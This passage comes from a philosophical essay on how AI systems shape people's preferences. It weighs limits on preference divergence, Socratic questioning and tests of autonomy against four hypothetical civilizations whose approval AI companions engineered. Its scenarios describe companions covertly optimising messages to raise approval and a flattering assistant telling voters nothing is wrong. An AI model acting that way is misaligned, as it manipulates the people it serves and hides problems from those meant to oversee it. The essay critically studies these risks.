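
He would also have platforms ask users what they want to see. This seems better than guessing from their behaviour, but it is not neutral, because, as Brown accepts, people form some preferences only when someone asks about them. A platform that asks a teenager whether she would like more videos about losing weight may give her a wish she did not have before. Brown also worries that users with too much control would never come across anything unexpected. House, for example, would probably not have asked for the playlist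 that made her think about her sexuality.

### A limit on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran would limit how much an AI system changes people's preferences in the first place. They cite *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, among recent work on how social life and context shape preferences. But they think most of this work is about which values an AI should follow, and neglects how AI affects the way people form those values.

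Their limit compares two paths. One is how a person's preferences would probably develop with the system, and the other is how they would probably develop under a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. In their notation, θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, π is the way the system behaves, π₀ is the baseline, E is the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The divergence at time t is then:

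Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

The system must keep the sum of the divergences over time at or below a total budget B, and the divergence at any one time at or below a maximum, δmax.

For example, suppose a number from 0 to 100 represents how strongly a user prefers short videos to long articles, and the distance is the difference between two such numbers. Let B be 25 and δmax be 6.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
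|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected preference under the baseline | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | |
| Expected preference with the recommender | 40 | 43 | 47 | 50 | 50 | |
| Divergence | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 20 |

The total of 20 is within the budget, but the divergence of 7 in week 3 exceeds the maximum, so the limit rules out this recommender.

This test is attractive partly because it does not rely on what the person thinks afterwards. Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is that people would endorse what happened to them, judging by the preferences they end up with. Beth would meet that condition, since the dean's team gave her preferences that lead her to approve of her new life. But the team moved her a long way from where she would otherwise have been, so its influence would exceed the limit.

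Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum in the formula to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any moment. A system that shifted the user by 6 points overnight would satisfy it, while one that shifted her by a point a week would break it in the seventh week. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one week to the next.

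Using expected values causes another problem. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to push the user's preference up to 60 or down to 20, depending on which video she sees first. Her expected preference is 40, so if the baseline is also 40, the divergence is zero even though the system is certain to change her preference a lot. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes, not just the averages, would fix this.

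Choosing the baseline is harder, because almost anything can fall within or outside the limit depending on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline varies with the context. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what pupils care about. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction.

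If an AI had run the programme that led malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh to demand clean water, it would have moved their preferences far from what they would have been without it. A strict limit on such changes would have forbidden the programme. If the baseline were instead what the women would have wanted had they grown up with clean water and good schools, the programme might have brought them closer to it, in which case the limit would have permitted the programme. But to choose this baseline, someone has to decide which conditions are good for people, as a substantive test does.

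It also matters who chooses the baseline. A company might compare each new version of its app with last year's and keep the difference in users' preferences below 5 points. If every version pushed users in the same direction, their preferences could move by almost 50 points in ten years without the company breaking its rule. An outside regulator could require a fixed baseline, such as people who do not use the app, but only while there are enough of them to study.

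### Changing minds by asking questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) is more concerned with how an AI changes people's minds than with how much it changes them. He thinks AI systems should help people through open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did, rather than steer them towards conclusions somebody else has chosen.

Koralus gives the example of someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks her about a person who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. She changes her mind, because that person has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't seem to know it. Koralus argues that her new view is her own, even though the question came from somebody else, because she answered it using her own judgment.

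Koralus contrasts this with a hurried customer on a food delivery app who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A large banner shows what is most popular today, and the customer orders that because he is afraid of missing out, a reason he would not stand by if he thought about it. Koralus says that people aim for judgements that would stay the same whichever questions they considered from an appropriate range. He calls this erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question, and the customer loses it by switching from his usual order.

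On this view, an AI should behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that pupils consider the important questions but is happy for them to disagree with her. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers instead told the chatbots to argue for one side.

The main difficulty, which Koralus recognises, is that a sophist can look just like a philosopher. Imagine that the deferential wife asks an AI whether to move to another city for her husband's job. It could ask her what he would lose if they stayed, how she would feel if he resented her, and whether she could make new friends. Or it could ask what she would lose, whether he would move for her, and what she wanted to do before she married. All of these questions are fair, and she could answer each honestly, but the two conversations might well end differently. Koralus replies that the AI must itself be trying to find the truth.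 That seems right, but she cannot tell from its questions whether it is.

Someone also has to decide which questions are appropriate, since nobody can consider all of them. Koralus admits that this can never be fully settled. He would leave it to communities of people trying to find the truth, and let users choose which communities' questions their AI draws on. He also wants users to own and control their systems, which would make it harder for a government or company to choose everyone's questions. But that would not help the wife if she chose a community that shared her view of marriage. She could consider every question the AI asked and still decide to move, because nobody in that community had thought to ask what she wanted for herself.

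## A civilization persuaded by AI to approve of itself: the tests applied

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how one period's values could last indefinitely, argues that the subjects of a dictatorship with very advanced AI would more likely endorse it than secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them to endorse it. Many of the subjects might be AI systems whose makers had chosen their preferences, but people could probably choose the preferences of human children too. Rulers who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need to spy on anyone.

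Persuasion might do something similar to people who are already alive, though nobody has shown that AI can change a whole society's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for at least 14 days, a much smaller change than making people love how they live. To see what the tests could detect, suppose that AI can make the larger change too, and imagine four civilizations that all approve of themselves.

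### Four civilizations

In civilization A, most people die before fifty of diseases that doctors elsewhere can cure. They are often hungry, few can read, and they have no vote. Everyone has had an AI companion since early childhood. Its makers wanted people to accept these conditions, so the companion tried different messages on each person and kept using the ones that raised approval. People in A now believe that a short, hard life is noble, and don't know that anyone set out to make them think so.

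Civilization B has everything on Nussbaum's list, including good health, schooling and elections. People live in small towns, work about twenty hours a week, and have little interest in travelling or getting rich. Their companions used the same methods to make them love this way of life, and the people don't know this either.

C is like B, except that every child learns at age twelve what the companions did. The children also learn that the companions designed this lesson to make them glad about it, and they are glad.

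D has the same towns, working week and values, but no companions. Its people spent two centuries arguing about cities, work and money. They tried several ways of living, gave some up, and taught their children what they had learned.

A good test should discount A's approval and accept D's, because if D's approval doesn't count, hardly anyone's does. B and C are harder, and the right answer may depend on whether people's approval is supposed to show that they are doing well or to give somebody permission to rule them.

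### The verdicts

| Test | A: deprived and persuaded | B: well off and persuaded | C: like B, but knows | D: like B, through ordinary history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical endorsement | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Procedural independence | Discount | Discount | Discount | Accept |
| Non-alienation | Uncertain | Uncertain | Accept, unless something distorts reflection | Accept |
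| Covert influence | Discount | Discount | Accept | Accept |
| Capabilities list | Discount | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Trans-positional assessment | Discount, if outside evidence exists | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Khader's definition | Discount, if people might change | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Hierarchical endorsement accepts all four because the companions shaped both what people want and what they want to want. Pettigrew describes how this can happen without any plan. In his example, a gay man from a religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women may also come to prefer having that preference, with each higher level adapting in turn. In A, the companions did this deliberately.

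The verdicts on procedural independence depend on how the companions worked. The companions chose messages by their effect on approval, so they would have dropped a good objection to small towns as readily as a bad one. This presumably left people less able to question living in them. If the companions had given both reasons and objections and let people make up their minds, they would have been more like teachers, and the test might accept B. Accepting D is a little lenient, since its schools probably teach six-year-olds songs that praise the towns.

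Non-alienation depends on how people would react to learning the truth. Some people in A would be furious, especially if they also learned that people elsewhere live to eighty. Others might react like Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, who could be angry with the dean and still love her work. That reaction is more likely in B, where people's lives are good.

Under Colburn's test, an influence is covert if it could no longer explain a preference once people knew about it. A woman in B says she loves her town because neighbours matter. The fuller explanation is that a machine discovered which stories about neighbours worked on her, and she could hardly give that as her own reason. People in C cheerfully give that explanation as their reason, so the influence on them is no longer covert.

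Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, applies the same idea to well-being, proposing that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. This implies, implausibly, that the woman in B would gain nothing from having the small town she loves, while her counterpart in D, who loves hers in just the same way, would gain from it. *Colburn on covert influences* (2011), a reply to his earlier article, argues that he had not shown anything wrong with preferences formed covertly. The case of B supports that reply as far as well-being goes, but one can still object to what the companions did.

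The remaining tests depend mainly on how people live, so they discount only A's approval. Khader's definition wouldn't cover A, though, if the companions persuaded its people so thoroughly that nobody could imagine them changing. Part of her definition concerns the conditions under which people formed a preference, and one might count constant secret persuasion as a bad condition. But B would still pass, because a love of small towns doesn't conflict with basic flourishing.

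### Why some tests cannot separate B from D

Suppose a test considers only people's present attitudes and present conditions. Write T(a, c) for its verdict, where a stands for the attitudes and c for the conditions. If B and D are alike in both, then

T(a, c) for B = T(a, c) for D

whatever the test does with this information. It has to accept both or discount both. Adding an eleventh item to the list of capabilities would not help, and neither would asking about third-order desires, because B and D would match on those too.

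Someone who takes McKenna's hard line, that a person's history makes no difference to her freedom, may say that the test misses nothing. That seems reasonable if the question is how well people are doing. If B's people are as healthy and cheerful as D's, an observer can find this out directly, without relying on their approval.

It is less reasonable if the question is who may rule them. Suppose the council that built B's companions has governed ever since and answers its critics by citing its approval ratings. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, discusses a similar worry in the work of the philosopher Bernard Williams, that people's willingness to accept a regime may simply be a product of its power. Williams proposed asking whether they would still accept its legitimacy if they were not subject to its force.

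B's council uses no force, so it would pass on a literal reading of the question. One would have to ask instead whether people would accept the council if it had not shaped their opinions. They might, because it governs well, but their present approval cannot show that they would.

### Would B and D really be alike?

So far we have stipulated that B and D have exactly the same attitudes and conditions, but it is much harder to explain how this could be true.

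Suppose a study finds that teenagers in small towns are lonelier than teenagers in cities. People in D, who have argued about such things for generations, might build bigger schools, or some of them might move. People in B may never have had to defend their way of life, and might explain the study away or ignore it. A survey taken before the study would have found the same opinions in both places, but the two populations were already disposed to respond differently to evidence. An observer could discover this present difference without knowing anything about the past.

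The makers of the companions would have a reason to create such a difference. Forethought describes preferences that protect themselves, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and wanting to keep that desire. Makers who want approval to last would find such preferences useful, unless they had the foresight of Mele's Diana and could safely leave people as open to argument as D's people are.

However, some of D's people may also have stopped listening to objections. Their ancestors won the argument about cities, and the descendants might treat it as closed. Testing them by presenting objections would then make D look engineered. That result would be wrong about where D's values came from, but perhaps not about how much to trust them.

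The two civilizations may also differ in how much their values could still change. Forethought uses a definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. D's children sometimes reject what their parents taught them, which gives D a chance to correct its mistakes. In B, a companion influences each new child first. But D could also lose its chance to correct mistakes if its adults became so sure of their values that they had AI systems instil them in every later generation.

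People in B may also lack practical reason, which is on Nussbaum's list, because the companions gave each person her idea of a good life. She may still have this capability if it requires only that she be able to think about that idea now. But if it requires that she had a real chance to arrive at a different idea, she lacks it, and B does not have every listed good, contrary to its description.

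Political control raises the same problem. B holds elections, and its voters could switch the companions off. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which models people who rely on AI assistants, points out that controlling such a system requires both the power to override it and the ability to tell when to do so. It describes a "trust trap" in which people trust an assistant that fits their existing preferences, so they use it more, and its growing influence keeps them attached to those preferences. A flattering assistant can also hide a growing gap between its values and its user's. If voters in B ask their companions whether anything is wrong and hear that everything is fine, they will never see a reason to switch the companions off.

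On these more demanding readings, the capabilities list separates B from D, but only because it now includes conditions on how people came by their values and who can influence them. The list therefore does much of what a procedure would do, whereas Nussbaum thought that a good procedure turns into a list of goods.

It also matters whether the companions are still running. If the council can adjust them tomorrow, B's people are subject to its power today in a way that D's people are not, and an observer could confirm this by inspecting the system. Suppose instead that the companions broke down eighty years ago, and parents have since passed on the values through ordinary example and conversation. Their grandchildren can read anything, argue with anyone and leave. It is then hard to say what B lacks that D has, other than a better founding history.

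### People who know and approve

C causes the most trouble for Christman's later test. An observer of B has to guess whether people would feel alienated from their values if they knew the history, but in C everyone hears the full story at twelve and discusses it again at school, at home and in old age, and hardly anyone minds.

The only part of the test that could still exclude them is the ban on distorted reflection. Christman rules out influences that guarantee a particular result, and C's lesson comes close to guaranteeing one. But D's schools make sure that nearly every child leaves believing that slavery is wrong, and few people would say that this distorts the children's reflection, so a very reliable result is not enough to show distortion. The test therefore needs some other way to distinguish C's lesson from a good lesson about slavery. Saying that the children in C approve of something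 they should reject does not provide one unless there is an independent reason to reject it.

Enoch's account treats the same layers of approval differently. Enoch thinks that someone can make a preference her own by endorsing it later, even if injustice produced it. She may have to endorse it while understanding what was wrong with its origins, as the children of C seem to do. But Enoch adds that the motives behind her endorsement must not have the same defect. If the original shaping was unjust, the children's motives do have it, and so do the motives behind any further endorsement, since the companions shaped those too. On his account, then, knowing how their preferences were formed does not make those preferences the children's own.

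Openness counts for less than one might expect. Many writers define manipulation as hidden influence, and nobody hides anything from C's children, but Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that this definition is wrong. He uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. She can see what he is doing, and it still looks like manipulation.

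Klenk later proposes, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, that an influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why someone chose it. He applies this to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. By this test, C's lesson is manipulative if the companions tried forty versions and kept the one that left the most children grateful, even though all of it is true. A history teacher in D is not manipulating anyone if she picks her examples because they show why her pupils' ancestors left the cities, but she may be if she picks them to make the class cry.

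This criterion can be easier to apply to AI than to parents. It is hard to establish why a parent told a story in a certain way, but the makers of an AI system may have kept records of what they trained it to do. A record showing that they rewarded it for approval alone would be strong evidence. However, the criterion tests the influence, not the resulting opinion. The version of the story that left children most grateful may have worked because it contained the best reasons for living in small towns.

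An independent standard for reflection could start by asking whether the reflection would have reached a different conclusion if there had been something to object to. One test would be for the companions to give the same kind of lesson in A. If A's children also came away grateful, although they were hungry and would die young, the lesson would produce gratitude whatever it was about, and an observer could learn very little from C's gratitude. If A's children were appalled, the lesson would seem to leave people some ability to notice a bad life. This standard is partly substantive, because it requires agreeing that hunger and early death are bad, but it assumes far less than Nussbaum's list does and does not require deciding whether small towns are good.

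### When the companions have shaped every observer

Sen's method discounts A's approval only if there is outside evidence, such as a visiting nurse's report. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that if persuasive AI became widespread, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which AI systems they used most. If A's nurses, teachers and record-keepers all have companions too, and nobody visits from abroad, there may be no outside evidence for the method to use.

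An investigator in A could then compare as many positions as she liked and learn hardly more than if she had asked one person. The patient says she is well, the nurse agrees, and the district report gives the same assessment. Such agreement is normally reassuring because people in different positions tend to make different mistakes, but here the same companions shaped all three judgements.

The skeletons in A's cemeteries would remain as evidence, and someone who measured them could work out how young people die. But the investigator has a companion too, so she might not think to measure the bones, or she might read the result as proof of how nobly people in A live. Sen's method includes no procedure for cases where the companions have influenced every observer.

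A few differences between AI systems would help her detect the shaping. If two companies made the companions and wanted different things, people's opinions would vary with the brand they grew up with, a pattern that could not appear if one company supplied everyone. Someone who noticed that users of one brand thought hunger noble, while their neighbours with the other brand thought it merely unavoidable, would have evidence of the shaping without needing to know what the right opinion was.

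The method can correct less in B and C because no illness is hidden. It could still correct false beliefs, such as the belief that everybody in cities is miserable. But if people know all the relevant facts and still simply prefer small towns, their preference is not a mistake that someone in a better position could correct.

### How little approval reveals

An observer who cannot examine a civilization closely might still learn something from its approval of itself. How much she learns depends on how often other kinds of civilization would also approve of themselves. The numbers in the following example are invented.

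Suppose somebody has engineered the approval of 100 out of 1,000 civilizations. Of the engineered civilizations, 99% approve of themselves. So do 90% of the others, because most people like the way they live. The civilizations that approve of themselves are therefore 99 engineered ones and 810 others. If the observer learns that a civilization approves of itself, the chance that someone engineered its approval rises from 10% to 99 in 909, or 10.9%.

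The same calculation in terms of odds is:

odds after hearing approval = odds before × (0.99 ÷ 0.90) = (1 ÷ 9) × 1.1 ≈ 0.12

Approval multiplies the odds that a civilization was engineered by only 1.1. She would learn much more from disapproval. Of the civilizations that disapprove of themselves, 1 was engineered and 90 were not, so the chance that a disapproving civilization was engineered is about 1.1%.

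She may also want to know whether conditions in the civilization are good. Suppose they are good in nine out of ten civilizations, whether engineered or not. The engineered ones approve 99% of the time whatever their conditions. The others approve 95% of the time if conditions are good and 45% if they are bad, which gives the same 90% overall. The table shows how much approval multiplies the odds that conditions are good.

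| Share of civilizations that are engineered | Approval multiplies the odds of good conditions by |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.05 |

D's approval is honest, and in a world without engineered civilizations it would have been fairly good evidence. But an observer who cannot tell D from B has to trust D's approval less as civilizations like B become more common.

She can learn more by watching how people react to a good objection, such as the study of lonely teenagers. Suppose 60% of ordinary civilizations that approve of themselves would change something in response, but only 5% of engineered ones would. If the civilization she has found changes nothing, the odds that it was engineered rise by a factor of 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4, which raises the probability from 10.9% to 22.5%. If it does change something, the probability falls to 1%. A single failure to change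 is far stronger evidence of engineering than another satisfaction survey would be, though it isn't proof.

### Combining the tests

No single test in the table does everything one might want, so it makes sense to combine them. Enoch allows for this, since on his view inner conflict may be one way for a preference to fall short of full autonomy, and having been shaped by injustice is another. The combinations below differ in how many of the persuaded civilizations they catch and in how they treat D.

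| Discount approval if | Discounts | False alarm on D? |
|---|---|---|
| it fails the capabilities list and the covert-influence test | A | No |
| it fails either of those tests | A and B | No |
| it fails the capabilities list or procedural independence | A, B and C | Not if ordinary schooling is acceptable |
| it conflicts with the capabilities list or anyone shaped it on purpose | All four | Yes |
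| people feel inner conflict about it or injustice shaped it | A, perhaps B and C | Often |

Discounting approval only if it fails both the list and the covert-influence test produces very few false alarms, but it doesn't discount approval in B or C. This might suit a foreign government deciding whether to intervene, since nobody in B or C needs rescuing. Terlazzo's proposal doesn't discount approval in B or C either, because it depends on whether people had decent options, and people there can move to a city whenever they like.

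Discounting all deliberately shaped preferences would affect every engineered civilization, but it would also affect D. Kanwal and Tran point out that deliberate shaping has respectable defenders. Aristotle thought moral education should form people's desires through habit, and some democratic theorists think teaching tolerance and fairness is one of the main duties of public institutions. D's parents and teachers meant their pupils to become kind. Discounting preferences shaped in this way would leave D with only those its people picked up by accident.

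Enoch's condition about injustice looks more promising. He discusses someone with bad preferences whom others improve by unjust means, and says that the new preferences still fall short of autonomy even though their content is fine. That is close to what happened in B. The injustice in A is hunger, but people in B have everything they are owed, except perhaps that nobody should have tampered with their values. Enoch warns that the injustice cannot simply be this same attack on their autonomy, because the account would then be circular, but he allows an earlier violation of autonomy to explain a later defect. So he could say that the companions wronged a girl by deceiving her when she was six, and that this is why her approval at forty is not fully her own.

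D is a harder case for Enoch. Like any real civilization, it has a history of injustice, and some of its best values may have come from that injustice. Pettigrew describes a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency but cannot overcome his society's persecution alone. He grudgingly joins a group of activists and over the years comes to value working with others for its own sake. In another case, a society lets boys do as they please because it thinks men are naturally wise, but corrects girls when they are cruel or selfish. The girls grow up with better values than the boys. Injustice shaped the preferences of both the activist and the girls, but Pettigrew would not call either less than autonomous. If D's people learned to share because landlords had once driven their families off the land, Enoch's condition might wrongly discount their love of sharing.

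Enoch has several replies. He says that, to be discounted, a preference must depend on the injustice in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and the victim learns to love playing it, the crime helped cause that love but does not discredit it. This helps less with the activist, who came to value solidarity because he had an injustice to fight. Enoch can also say that autonomy comes in degrees, and that the activist has since made the preference his own. Both replies seem right, but they replace a simple rule with case-by-case judgement. And since the injustice must normally have been done to the person who holds the preference, the landlords' crimes would not count against the preferences of people born in D long afterwards.

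*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) holds that if an AI system can change people's preferences, what they buy or spend time on does not by itself show that they are better off. It proposes that the more powerful the system's influence, the more one should ask for reflective endorsement, chances to contest the system, disclosure of what it does, ways to reverse it, and independent measures of well-being. An advantage of applying this to whole civilizations is that the requirements would be lighter for D, where no one had that much influence over everybody else.

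However, a long list of requirements also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five requirements wrongly fails one in ten civilizations like D and correctly fails six in ten like B, and that the results are independent. Discounting approval after a single failure would catch 99% of civilizations like B, but it would also discount 41% of those like D. Requiring at least three failures would reduce false alarms to less than 1% but would catch only 68% of civilizations like B. In practice the results would not be independent, because a maker skilled enough to get a civilization past one requirement could probably get it past several.

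C might meet all five requirements. It discloses everything, its people endorse the result, their health is excellent, and they can protest or give up their companions whenever they want. But someone who gives up a companion at thirty may still be shaped by the effect it had on them at three. A stricter form of reversibility would need people who grew up without companions. Suppose a mountain valley in C never had them, and some of its people spend a few years in the towns and a few in a city. If most of them then choose the towns for reasons they can explain, C's approval starts to look about as trustworthy as D's. If nearly all of them choose the city, the people who grew up with companions may still be living well, but an observer should stop treating their contentment as evidence that small towns are the better place to live.
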